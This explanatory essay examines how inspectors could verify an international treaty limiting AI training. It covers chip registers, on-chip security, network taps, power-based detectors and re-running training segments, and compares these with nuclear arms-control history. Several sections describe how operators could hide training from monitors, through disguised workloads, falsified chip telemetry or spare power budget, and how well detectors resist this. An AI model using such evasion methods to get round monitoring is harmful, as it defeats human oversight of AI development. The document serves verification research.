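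In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the blogger Laiba Rehman (2026) objects to the call for "periodic" audits in the committee's text. Rehman argues that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, since an owner who knows the date can move chips beforehand. Iraq's plan to divert its reactor fuel likewise relied on a predictable inspection schedule. The Commerce Department could fix the problem in its rules without a change in the law.

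Eastland reports that on 3 December the last congressional leader whose consent was needed agreed to put the act and two other bills into the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and their equivalents to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act would tighten controls on chipmaking machines. None of the three is law yet, but their chances are good because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

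The Trump administration decided to allow exports to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation older than Blackwell, in return for a 25% payment to the government, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). A January 2026 rule capped the number at half of Nvidia's cumulative American sales of the chip, according to Epoch AI. By its latest earnings call, Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s to China, though it still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the quarter to October.

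This is a mixed result for a future treaty. Fewer legal sales mean fewer chips in China, but smuggled chips, unlike licensed ones, have no known buyer. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China during the months in 2025 when Washington restricted an earlier chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market.

The proposed American system would also be one-sided, because it covers exported chips and would send its reports to American companies and officials. Most of the world's AI chips are in the United States, where China could not count them. A treaty could reuse the technology and record-keeping practices, but it would need inspectors and servers that both governments trusted.

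### Uranium and chips compared

Uranium is easier to detect than chips once it is missing from official records. A hidden enrichment plant can leave particles that inspectors find years later by wiping surfaces for dust. This method was an important part of the IAEA's response to Iraq, but chip inspectors would have no equivalent. A hidden chip uses electricity and gives off heat like any other computer, and it leaves no trace once removed. Inspectors would therefore depend more on factory records, whistleblowers and intelligence. The US Senate passed a bill in May 2026 that would pay informants 10% to 30% of the fines in chip-smuggling cases, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

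Enrichment equipment is much easier to make than a leading AI chip, which no ordinary engineering company could produce. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and an ordinary engineering company in Malaysia made thousands of the parts for Libya. Chips also go out of date and fail within years, whereas plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years. If inspectors controlled the chip factories, the chips they had missed would therefore matter less over time, unless better algorithms made each of them more useful.

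China's own production is the main exception to the narrow supply chain. For now it is small and passes through a few plants for processors, memory and packaging, so inspectors could monitor it if Beijing let them in. Export controls can't replace that access, and there will be more to inspect as Chinese production grows. A treaty signed soon would also need a census of the chips already in both countries, which would probably miss some. The danger from the missed chips would depend on how many a violator needs and how quickly the other parties would notice a violation.

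## Whether inspectors could tell what AI chips are used for

A register of chips would tell inspectors where each chip is but not what it is computing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the inspectors' problem into four tasks:

1. Confirm that each declared use happened as declared, so that a model really came from the stated code and data.
2. Confirm that the declared use was allowed, for example by testing the model for dangerous abilities.
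3. Confirm that the known data centres did nothing else on a large scale.
4. Confirm that there are no hidden data centres or large scattered stocks of chips.

The fourth task depends mostly on tracking chips from the factory. A violator needs to get past only one of the four, so a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for months. That covers frontier training, but the MIRI draft would also require monitoring of clusters just over the size of 16 H100s.

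The proposal has six layers of checks, three that use equipment and three that rely on people. Each layer should be able to cover all four tasks on its own, so a violator would have to defeat all six.

### Chips, cables and sensors

The first layer uses security features inside the chip. With secure boot, a chip starts only if its basic software is an approved version. That software could then sign a record of every job, stating which code and data produced which model. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on secret data without showing the data to each other. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted it with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, running safety tests on a model confidentially.

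In principle, inspectors could verify more with these features than with any other layer, because the features record the computation itself. But they are not yet secure enough. Lone researchers with small budgets have broken such features in leading companies' products, and Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions in 2024. Under a treaty, the attacker could be a government, as with location checks, and that government might also influence the company that designed the chips. Engineers usually cannot repair a flaw in finished hardware, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

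The second layer is network taps, separate devices that copy some of the data passing between chips. Inspectors could use the copies to check whether the traffic matches the declared job. Engineers could fit taps between existing servers. Tapping the links between individual chips would reveal more, but these carry terabytes a second through proprietary parts that manufacturers would have to redesign. Even between servers, a tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so it could keep only a random sample. Nobody has yet found a reliable way to confirm from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared program.

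*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting the tap at the edge of the data centre instead. The device calculates a hash of everything that enters or leaves, which is a short string that changes if the data changes and can't be used to reconstruct the data. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, but could later demand that the company produce the data behind any of them for inspection in a secure facility. The device also rewrites the timing and spare fields of messages, where an operator might hide information. Optical splitters let each side observe what the other's equipment does, so neither has to trust a processor that the other supplied.

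This would make it hard to send the results of a hidden training run out over the network, though it would not stop the run itself. START inspectors likewise controlled the exits at missile plants, but a missile needs a large vehicle to move it. A trained model fits on portable drives, so the data centre would also need guards. The device is still a design, but Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

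The third layer uses sensors that measure power, temperature or electromagnetic emissions. Inspectors can clamp a current sensor around a cable without help from the chip, so this layer suits existing data centres. The readings indicate roughly how heavily the chips are being used and sometimes the kind of work. They cannot show which model the chips are training, so Baker and colleagues combine them with re-running parts of the declared work. The main difficulty is estimating the number of operations from the power reading, since a chip may use anything from under 1% to about 90% of its capacity.

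### People who would know

A large AI project is hard to keep secret from its own staff. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. Baker and colleagues suggest that relevant employees regularly visit an office secured by the inspectors, where they could read what their employer had declared about their work and say whether it was true. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so the employer could not tell who had reported something. Rewards could also encourage reporting. The US securities regulator, for example, awarded whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023.

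The fifth layer is interviews, which might expose people who do not intend to reveal anything, because everyone in a group has to tell the same lie. The sixth is national intelligence, which can use spies, intercepted messages and hacking without the other state's permission. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies.

These three layers need no new hardware and could start soon after governments agreed to them. They can also expose attempts to defeat the equipment, because those attempts would need accomplices. Their reliability is hard to estimate, because a government could limit a violation to a small group of carefully chosen people. That group could be even smaller if AI systems take over more of the engineering.

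| Layer | Does it work with installed chips? | Nearest nuclear practice |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Only if existing features prove secure enough | Flight data that missiles broadcast during tests, which START I made each side share |
| Network taps | Between servers, yes; between chips, not without redesign | Monitoring the gates of missile plants |
| Power and other sensors | Yes | Instruments that the IAEA installs in large plants |
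| Whistleblowers | Yes | No close match; financial regulation is a better model |
| Interviews | Yes | UN inspectors' interviews with Iraqi weapons scientists |
| National intelligence | Yes | National technical means and tips to the IAEA |

Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every obstacle they identified. But they warned that violators could probably get around the three equipment layers until engineers had built working versions and tested them against attacks.

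### Checking one training run from start to finish

Suppose a treaty allows large training runs if companies declare them, and a company declares the 90-day run on 20,000 H100s from the earlier example, which takes about 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

The company declares the code, data, settings and amount of computation it will use. This declaration alone rules nothing out, but it gives inspectors a specific claim to test. Once the model exists, they can also check it against the treaty's rules.

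To commit to a record of the training run, the company saves a checkpoint, a copy of all the model's adjustable numbers, about once an hour and immediately gives inspectors its hash. After 90 days, the inspectors have about 2,000 hashes but have seen none of the checkpoints' contents. The company can't change its record of the run after learning which parts the inspectors want to examine.

The inspectors choose some of the hourly segments at random to re-run. The company loads the starting checkpoint and data for each one into a trusted cluster, a small data centre that both sides guard. The inspectors supply the machines, which repeat the hour's training and compare the result with the next checkpoint. The company makes sure that only the verdict leaves the building.

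If 5% of the segments were false, re-running 60 of them would give a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment. A trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s working at the same efficiency would need about 54 days to repeat those 60, which are 3% of the run. The IAEA also sends samples to laboratories, but a laboratory cannot repeat a month of a reactor's operation. The ability to repeat a computation is one of the few things that make AI easier to verify than nuclear material.

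Re-running makes it unlikely that the company invented a large part of the record. It doesn't prove that the training happened as described, because someone might construct a false record that passes. To make this harder, Baker and colleagues would require verifiably random starting numbers and a random order of training data. They would also check that each checkpoint has memorised the data it was most recently trained on, as real models do. Researchers have tested these defences only in limited experiments. Some reinforcement learning can't use a random order because the model generates its own training data as it goes, so that kind of training needs other checks.

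An honest re-run can also give a slightly different answer. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit, and these differences may grow over many steps. Allowing for them leaves some room for cheating. *ReplayAudit* (2026) tests training with arithmetic that always rounds in the same way. It reproduced all 2,100 tested steps exactly on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and most of those runs took 9% to 11% longer than ordinary training. For inference, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reproduced results exactly, even on different Nvidia chips, without slowing the original work. *OVIG* (2026) instead accepts differences between machines if they are as small as honest training would produce.

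Much of this work serves customers who pay another company to train a model and want proof that it did the job. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the supplier commits to hashes of intermediate results from blocks of the model. The customer then picks some training steps and layers, and a protected part of a processor re-runs them without revealing the model. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation was correct while revealing nothing else, would make re-running unnecessary. According to *OVIG*, such proofs still require too much computation for routine training of large models. Commercial demand may improve these tools before any treaty exists, but checking a supplier is a much weaker test of them than checking a government that is trying to deceive another.

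**Accounting for the power.** The company might have run the declared training honestly and done something else as well. So the inspectors compare the energy the cluster used with the energy the declared work needed. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, write the total energy as

$$E = r_d C_d + r_h C_h + E_0$$

where $C_d$ and $C_h$ are the numbers of declared and hidden operations, $r_d$ and $r_h$ are the energy that each kind of operation takes, and $E_0$ is overhead such as cooling. The meter measures only $E$. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. If the declared work took less energy than inspectors have to allow for, the operator could spend the difference on hidden work. The most it could hide within this energy budget is

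$$C_h^{\max} = \frac{(r_d^{\max} - r_d^{\min})\,C_d + \Delta E_0}{r_h^{\min}}$$

where $\Delta E_0$ is the uncertainty about the overhead. Hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

Kimpson and colleagues measured these quantities on Nvidia's A100, the predecessor to the H100. In the worst case, inspectors with only a power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity. This cautious upper limit can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. A schedule designed to look normal on the meter did hide work equal to at least 41% of capacity. When inspectors could re-run the declared work under known conditions and impose other restrictions, the upper limit fell to 5.9%.

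This resembles the IAEA's material balance for plutonium, but with a much larger error. At full speed, the 20,000 H100s could perform about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. If the 5.9% figure held for them, inspectors could miss 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is nine times the MIRI draft's limit but only about 2% of the computation estimated earlier for training on the scale of GPT-6 Astra. Power accounting would therefore work much better for verifying a freeze at the present frontier than a ban on everything above 10^24 FLOP. Even under a freeze, a government could in theory combine the hidden capacity of about 45 such clusters, but it would have to coordinate training across all of them and keep the project secret.

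### Distinguishing training from other work

Inspectors might only need to know whether a data centre is training any models, for instance if it has declared that it only runs existing ones. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) wrote in April that programs could already recognise training from power and network data when the operator cooperated, but that nobody had systematically tested them against deliberate disguise. Several researchers have since run such tests.

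In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) built a detector that recognises AI training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as temperature, power and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, and the detector identified training with 98.2% accuracy. They then tried 20 families of disguise over five rounds, improving the detector after each round. Its accuracy was between 43% and 87% against the hardest disguises it had not been trained on. An operator who controls the chip's software could also falsify the readings, so the method needs secure hardware.

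For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 17 language models and 25 other kinds of activity. Their detector separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. Training is recognisable mainly by the step that adjusts the model's numbers, which never happens in inference. The detector caught three of four methods of disguising training at least 99% of the time, but the fourth only 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule that looked for the adjustment step raised detection of the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by between 28% and 69%.

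Both detectors learned from examples of training, so a new disguise might defeat them. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded the work that an operator had declared and flagged anything that looked different. On one H200, the monitor flagged at least 99.9% of five-second periods of hidden training. It also detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared work, usually within about three seconds.

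The weak point is the reference recording. Leaving out a permitted activity usually causes constant false alarms, which at least reveal the problem. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can later miss training without any sign of failure. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording closely, just as the IAEA checks a plant's design before relying on instruments there.

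Kimpson's experiment, which used one chip, produced one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, a cluster of 20,000 chips would produce about 2,300 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could not investigate them all, but they could look for alarms on many chips at once, because a large training run would use thousands of chips together. Nobody has tested this. The experiment's model also had only 168 million parameters, far fewer than any frontier model.

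A single meter for a whole data centre would be easier to install. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to detect training from the data centre's power use. Chips that train together use more power while computing and less while exchanging results, and they repeat this cycle about once a second. The paper tested the method only on synthetic power data. In five-minute recordings, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training, with false alarms in 1% of recordings without training. One of eight disguises could hide training in up to 73% of recordings. Over a day, the method still caught at least 87% of training runs that used this disguise, and small experiments suggested that the disguise would require 93% to 267% more computation.

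These tests suggest that hiding training is possible but wastes computing power, so a violator would need more chips or more time. A government that expected a decisive advantage might accept needing twice as much of either. The detectors also do not show what a site is training, so they suit a complete ban on training better than a rule that allows some models and forbids others. In a mixed data centre, inspectors would still have to re-run parts of the declared work.

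### What inspectors could use before the tools are ready

Ansari grades 20 hardware methods on a scale from ready to speculative and finds that the ones most useful for a treaty are the least developed. Cloud companies' billing records are available now, but a secure meter that counts a chip's operations still needs research. One design would spread 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, taking up less than 1% of an H100 in total. Each block would stop essential functions when an allowance of computation ran out. Ansari cites an estimate that such a system would need 18 months to four years of development and another four years to become widespread. If work started now, it would become widespread between mid-2032 and late 2034.

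He argues that it may be enough for tampering with the hardware to leave evidence, as with IAEA seals, and that a treaty does not need hardware that nobody can break into. Requiring evidence of tampering is more realistic, but it works only if inspectors can return to look for that evidence.

Until better tools exist, inspectors would have to rely on physical access, which Scher and Thiergart think can often substitute for the missing technology. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven would send inspectors to data centres, four would use sensors or taps outside the chips, and only three would re-run declared work. Koopmanschap and Barten think states can control the chips they know about because they can always switch them off as a last resort, an option the MIRI draft includes. A shutdown is much easier to verify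 than any computation, but the owner loses all use of the chips.

Scher and Thiergart describe a less burdensome restriction, in which inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The chips could still run existing models, because text going to and from customers is a small amount of data. Training across several groups would be very inefficient, because the groups would have to exchange enormous sets of adjustments to the model, although methods that send fewer or smaller adjustments are improving. Inspectors would need to examine the cables but not the company's code.

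A single group of 128 H100s could still train a model by itself. At 40% of peak speed, it would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about seven and a half months, but a run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP would take about 250 years.

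## Whether states would accept the inspections, and how much checking is enough

Governments could refuse inspections even if every detector worked. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that such refusals are the main obstacle to limiting weapons. Arming is expensive, and two rivals could in principle agree to keep the same balance of power for less money. When rivals don't reach such an agreement, most scholars blame the fear of secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman think this explanation is incomplete, because a state that wants to prove it isn't cheating can allow inspections.

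### How much access a deal needs

In their model, state B could arm in secret and state A wants to prevent it. In each period B can pay a cost $k$ to try to arm, and the attempt succeeds with probability $\lambda$. If it fails, A notices it with probability $\tau$, which is higher if B admits inspectors. Without a deal, A may respond with war, sanctions or weapons of its own. A deal saves both states these costs, and A can use the saving to reward B for restraint. If future gains count as much as present ones, B keeps its promise when

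$$\left[\lambda+\tau(1-\lambda)\right]S \;\ge\; \lambda G-k$$

where $S$ is the largest reward A can offer and $G$ is how much better off B would be armed than punished. The left side is what B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

This sets a minimum level of monitoring, $\tau_{\min}$, which rises if B can arm faster or if the weapon would change the balance of power more. There is also a maximum, $\tau_{\max}$. Beyond it, the inspections would teach A so much about B's weaknesses that A would rather exploit them than keep the deal. An agreement based on inspections is possible only if

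$$\tau_{\min} \le \tau_{\max}$$

If inspections revealed nothing except compliance, there would be no maximum level of inspection, and the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. State A would see any cheating begin and could respond just as it would have without a deal. This is encouraging for an AI treaty, since people often assume superintelligence would be too tempting for any agreement to hold.

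However, the model leaves out the civilian value of what a treaty forbids. Coe and Vaynman mention that the great powers of the 1920s could have made armies easier to check by banning all motor vehicles, but at great cost to their economies. A halt to AI training would involve a similar trade-off. They also point out that a limit of one hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons would matter less. The same reasoning suggests that a ban on superintelligence, which is also a limit of zero, would need more monitoring than a higher limit would.

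### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, but it continued to obstruct inspectors. The United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the UN inspection teams. Inspectors needed to see his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work but were also his homes. They needed to question the Special Security Office, which had concealed the weapons programmes and also protected him. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved such sites. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. A government that kept inspectors out of a data centre might likewise be hiding something unrelated to the treaty.

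The great naval powers limited their battleships without inspections, in treaties signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers would notice it. Attempts to limit armies and air forces failed. Factories that made commercial aircraft could quickly switch to making bombers, so governments would have needed inspectors to check a limit on air forces. Britain refused to admit inspectors because they would have revealed military stocks so low that France would have doubted Britain's promise to help defend it.

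The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but signed SALT I in 1972. The freeze would have required inspections, which the Soviet Union rejected and American officials privately did not want in American factories. By 1972 the two countries could count missile launchers by satellite, so negotiators limited launchers instead of missiles and dropped inspections.

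Coe and Vaynman calculate that these three arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. Much of their evidence comes from what officials said about their own fears. But officials may complain of spying when they have other reasons to object, and in the 1980s Soviet leaders came to suspect their own generals of doing this.

Applied to AI, the theory implies that inspections are safer for the United States than for China, because private companies own the American sites and a free press already reports on most things there. But American companies have the more advanced models, so they have more to lose if an inspector steals one.

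### Missiles, microbes and data centres

This trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) rates 24 weapons technologies on two scales. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, based on what the equipment looks like, how people make and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need to see more when military and civilian uses look alike, and they learn more about things the treaty doesn't cover when the technology is widely used. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of these problems a "dead zone".

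| Technology | Can observers tell forbidden uses from permitted ones? | How widely is it in use? | What states agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles since about 1970 | Yes | Narrowly | Limits that satellites could check |
| Warships | Yes | Widely | Limits without inspectors |
| Plants that make nuclear fuel | No | Narrowly | Regular inspections |
| Biotechnology since 1953 | No | Widely | A ban with no inspection system |
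| AI data centres | Partly | Widely, though few sites train frontier models | Nothing yet |

Missiles only gradually became easy to distinguish from space rockets. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for satellites and missiles. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and took off from well-known sites. Vaynman and Volpe think this change removed the need to inspect civilian rockets, whereas Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for SALT I. Both could be right, since photographs can distinguish missiles from space rockets only if the two look different.

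Biological agents are microscopic, and Daley notes that the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a weapon. An inspector who looked closely enough to tell which one it was making would also see a company's valuable processes. Daley adds that talks on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention failed partly because of ordinary political disputes, such as those over export controls.

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone and expect efforts to control it to face "insurmountable challenges". They are writing about military applications, where the difference between a weapon and a civilian product may lie deep in the source code. Power sensors can often detect training without reading code, so data centres would belong near the middle of the first scale under a ban on all training. Data centres would be much closer to biotechnology if the rule allowed some models and forbade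 others.

Data centres rank high on the second scale. One cluster may serve businesses, intelligence agencies and the armed forces, and Daley warns that a monitor could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power. Governments could reduce this problem by moving all large training runs to separate sites, which would be more like nuclear plants. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal secrets from West Germany's civil nuclear industry, but they raised no wider military concern. They also saw that inspections would reassure Moscow that their country was not building a bomb.

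A technology can also become harder to limit by treaty as its uses spread. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without requiring inspections, when satellites did only a few specialised jobs. Over the next decade, satellites became useful to ordinary armies and businesses, and spacecraft became able to dock with one another, an ability that can be used to repair a satellite or to sabotage it. American and Soviet negotiators tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons and failed each time. Companies and armed forces are adopting AI quickly, so an AI treaty may become harder to check the longer governments wait.

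### Counting weapons without revealing their design

In the first round of talks on the INF Treaty, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". American officials then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in the United States, where factories held secrets about stealth aircraft and radar. Coe and Vaynman recount that officials nicknamed the plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because Soviet inspectors could have demanded to visit the Kellogg's plant that made the cereal. The CIA recommended against any on-site inspections.

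The hardest case was a Soviet factory that made both the SS-25 missile, which the treaty would allow, and the SS-20, which it would ban. The two missiles had identical first stages but second stages of different sizes. American engineers designed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that measured the second stage through the closed canister, so inspectors could tell which missile was inside without learning how it worked. The Soviets later complained that the images were several centimetres larger than the agreement allowed.

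The scanner was only part of the reason for the agreement. Soviet political leaders had also decided that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and disorder. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the general staff objected that inspectors of the Soviet forces in Europe would "see all that shame". The political leaders overruled him. By 1987 Moscow was proposing to let inspectors inside missile factories, which was more than Washington wanted.

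START I and New START also let inspectors count the warheads on a missile. Inspectors could look at the missile's front end, but the host first covered the warheads to hide their design. Under New START, the host declared how many warheads each missile at a base carried, and the inspectors then chose one missile to check. Every missile also had its own identifying number. Inspectors could use a radiation detector to test objects that the host said were not nuclear.

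Most of these devices have a counterpart for model weights and code. A model's hash works like a missile's identifying number, and a trusted cluster that releases only a verdict serves the same purpose as the covers. The closest match to the X-ray scanner is a power sensor that looks for the step in training that adjusts the weights, because it measures only the feature that separates forbidden from permitted work.

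A leak from an inspection could do more harm with AI than with nuclear weapons. An inspector who copied a model's weights would have the model itself, whereas one who glimpsed a warhead would still need years to build a copy. A good idea for an algorithm may also be short enough to memorise. Inspectors should therefore see as little as possible and leave the checking to machines that both sides have examined.

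Daley calls for "filterability", meaning that the inspected side must be able to check what the equipment collected, kept and passed on. Engineers would also have to test how much a rival could learn by asking many questions and combining the answers with other information. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but Daley considers it conjecture that the same approach would work against a government.

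States could also use a third party that reports only whether a country is complying. Coe and Vaynman note that this would remove the trade-off if both sides trusted the third party, but Iraq had good reason not to trust the UN teams. In *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*, a talk on AI verification, Robert Trager suggests that companies supplying computing power could act as intermediaries within each country. These companies already know a good deal about their customers' computing, so using them would expose few new secrets. A treaty would still need a monitor that both governments trusted.

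Negotiators can also leave some sites out of inspections. The 2015 Iran deal let inspectors closely monitor reactors and centrifuge plants but did not give them easy access to the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Coe and Vaynman defend the omission, arguing that visits would have helped the United States choose targets. Iran could not have built a bomb at those bases without uranium or plutonium, which inspectors were monitoring elsewhere. An AI treaty could likewise leave military data centres closed to inspectors if the chip accounts showed that they held too few chips to matter.

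### A score for 31 agreements

Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, scored the verification provisions of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. The scores combine six features:

- the number of verification mechanisms
- how deep the inspectors' access goes
- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties
- whether inspections happen automatically
- whether the text provides for national technical means
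- how many stages of a weapon's life the checks cover

The number of mechanisms and the depth of access have the largest weights. Wan and colleagues chose the weights themselves, and their online tool lets readers change them.

| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.7 |
| New START | 56.8 |
| INF Treaty | 53.7 |
| Iran deal | 48.8 |
| Open Skies Treaty | 36.5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.8 |
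| Antarctic Treaty | 17.4 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.8 |

Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but with many exceptions. Wan and colleagues think politics better explains the exceptions. The United States and the Soviet Union had the motive and the means to demand strict checks from each other, while agreements among many countries tended to be weaker. For AI, they expect states to accept reporting duties and checks triggered by certain events, but not deep access to models and training data.

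The scores come from a two-day research event in April 2026 and are best read as a rough ranking of the treaties' written terms. The Antarctic Treaty scores very low, yet its members may inspect any station in Antarctica at any time. The Soviet Union accepted those inspections in 1959 while refusing them on its own territory. This fits Coe and Vaynman's theory, because Antarctica held no Soviet military secrets. An inspection right can also look strong in the text and go unused. According to NDU Press (2018), no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention had ever requested a challenge inspection.

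### Three inspections or seven

The scores don't show how much checking is enough. The United States and the Soviet Union argued over that for five years when they tried to ban all nuclear tests. Underground tests were the difficulty, because seismic stations could confuse them with earthquakes. In 1958 a conference of experts from both sides concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how American analysts then overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, which made more inspections seem necessary.

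By 1960 the United States wanted about 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, while the Soviet Union offered three. The Soviets withdrew their offer in November 1961 and renewed it a year later. *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (Dean 1963), by the American negotiator Arthur Dean, gives the basis for the American figure. The United States wanted to inspect one in five of the events that seismic stations could not identify. Soviet scientists counted at most 60 such events a year, which gave 12 inspections, and American scientists counted up to 100, which gave 20. Better instruments later let Dean ask for eight to ten. He argued that with only two or three, the United States would always have to hold one in reserve. He also denied a Soviet claim that he had already agreed to three.

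In February 1963 the American demand fell to seven, and according to Burr and Montford, President Kennedy would have considered six or even five. A simple calculation shows what was at stake. Suppose stations record 60 unexplained events in a year, five of them are secret tests, and inspectors choose events at random. The chance that they visit at least one test site is

$$P = 1-\frac{\binom{55}{n}}{\binom{60}{n}}$$

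for $n$ inspections. This gives 23% for three inspections, 47% for seven and 69% for twelve. Intelligence would improve these odds, and difficulty in finding evidence at the site would lower them. Seven inspections were therefore clearly better than three, but no formula could say whether a 47% risk of exposure would deter Moscow, or whether 23% would.

Inspections also had a purpose beyond deterrence. President Eisenhower valued them partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was.

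Critics also pointed out that a tester could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The physicist Edward Teller cited this possibility to argue against a full ban. Experiments confirmed the principle, and RAND's *Concealment of Underground Explosions* estimated that a cavity in salt could make the signal 300 times weaker than that of a tightly packed explosion in Nevada rock. It concluded that someone might hide a 20-kiloton test in a cavity no larger than some that already existed.

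Making such a cavity is a large project. The figures in the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) imply that fully muffling a one-kiloton explosion at a depth of one kilometre would take a cavity about 50 metres across. By the usual scaling, 20 kilotons would need one about 136 metres across, although a smaller cavity would still partly muffle the explosion. Opponents of a ban stressed that the method worked, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity unnoticed. The 1963 treaty avoided the argument by leaving underground tests legal.

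In *The Politics of Verification*, the political scientist Nancy Gallagher studied these negotiations from Eisenhower to Clinton. She found that American assumptions about verification shaped the domestic debate in ways that made agreement harder. Daley concludes from her work that what counts as "adequate" verification is a political judgement. Instruments have measurable limits, but politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, similarly concluded in 1985 that there is no general answer to how much verification is enough, so states have to negotiate it each time.

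For example, the Bush administration concluded that nobody could effectively verify a proposed ban on making uranium and plutonium for weapons. The Obama administration then agreed to negotiate a ban with "effective verification". Ford (2009) complained in *FMCT Verification* that the new administration had not explained why the earlier conclusion was wrong.

Negotiators of an AI treaty would similarly have to decide how large a hidden training run can be before it matters, how likely inspectors must be to find it, and how much weight to give evasion methods that nobody has tried at scale.

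### Whether fear and doubt feed each other

Daley draws three warnings from arms control: evidence of compliance is mixed with secret information, better monitoring can also make spying easier, and deciding how much verification is enough is a political judgment. His main claim is that in AI these problems will make one another worse. A government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the treaty use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying.

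He expects AI to speed this up. Even short reports on chip use might show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing is, especially when combined with satellite images and hiring records. A government handing over data today also has to worry about what a rival's future AI systems could extract from it.

By the 1990s, monitors could detect nuclear explosions above one kiloton with high probability, compared with five kilotons in 1958. The US Senate still rejected the comprehensive nuclear test ban in October 1999, after senators repeatedly objected that nobody could verify it. Sykes (2000), in *False and Misleading Claims About Verification During the Senate Debate*, observes that opponents had been saying for 45 years that other countries would cheat undetected.

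In other cases, demands for inspection fell. Between 1960 and 1963 the United States reduced its demand from 20 inspections to seven, partly because its instruments had improved. Satellites let it drop inspections altogether for SALT I. In the INF talks, Washington asked for less access to protect its own secrets, which helped produce a treaty. Negotiators can therefore avoid Daley's cycle, though he may be right that AI makes it stronger. Nobody can test that claim yet, because no government has inspected another's AI data centres.

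The cycle seems to break when inspectors have something definite to look for, such as a silo or the second stage of a missile. It persisted with the test ban because someone might always hide a smaller explosion. A low compute threshold would cause the same problem, while a limit near the present frontier would leave less doubt.

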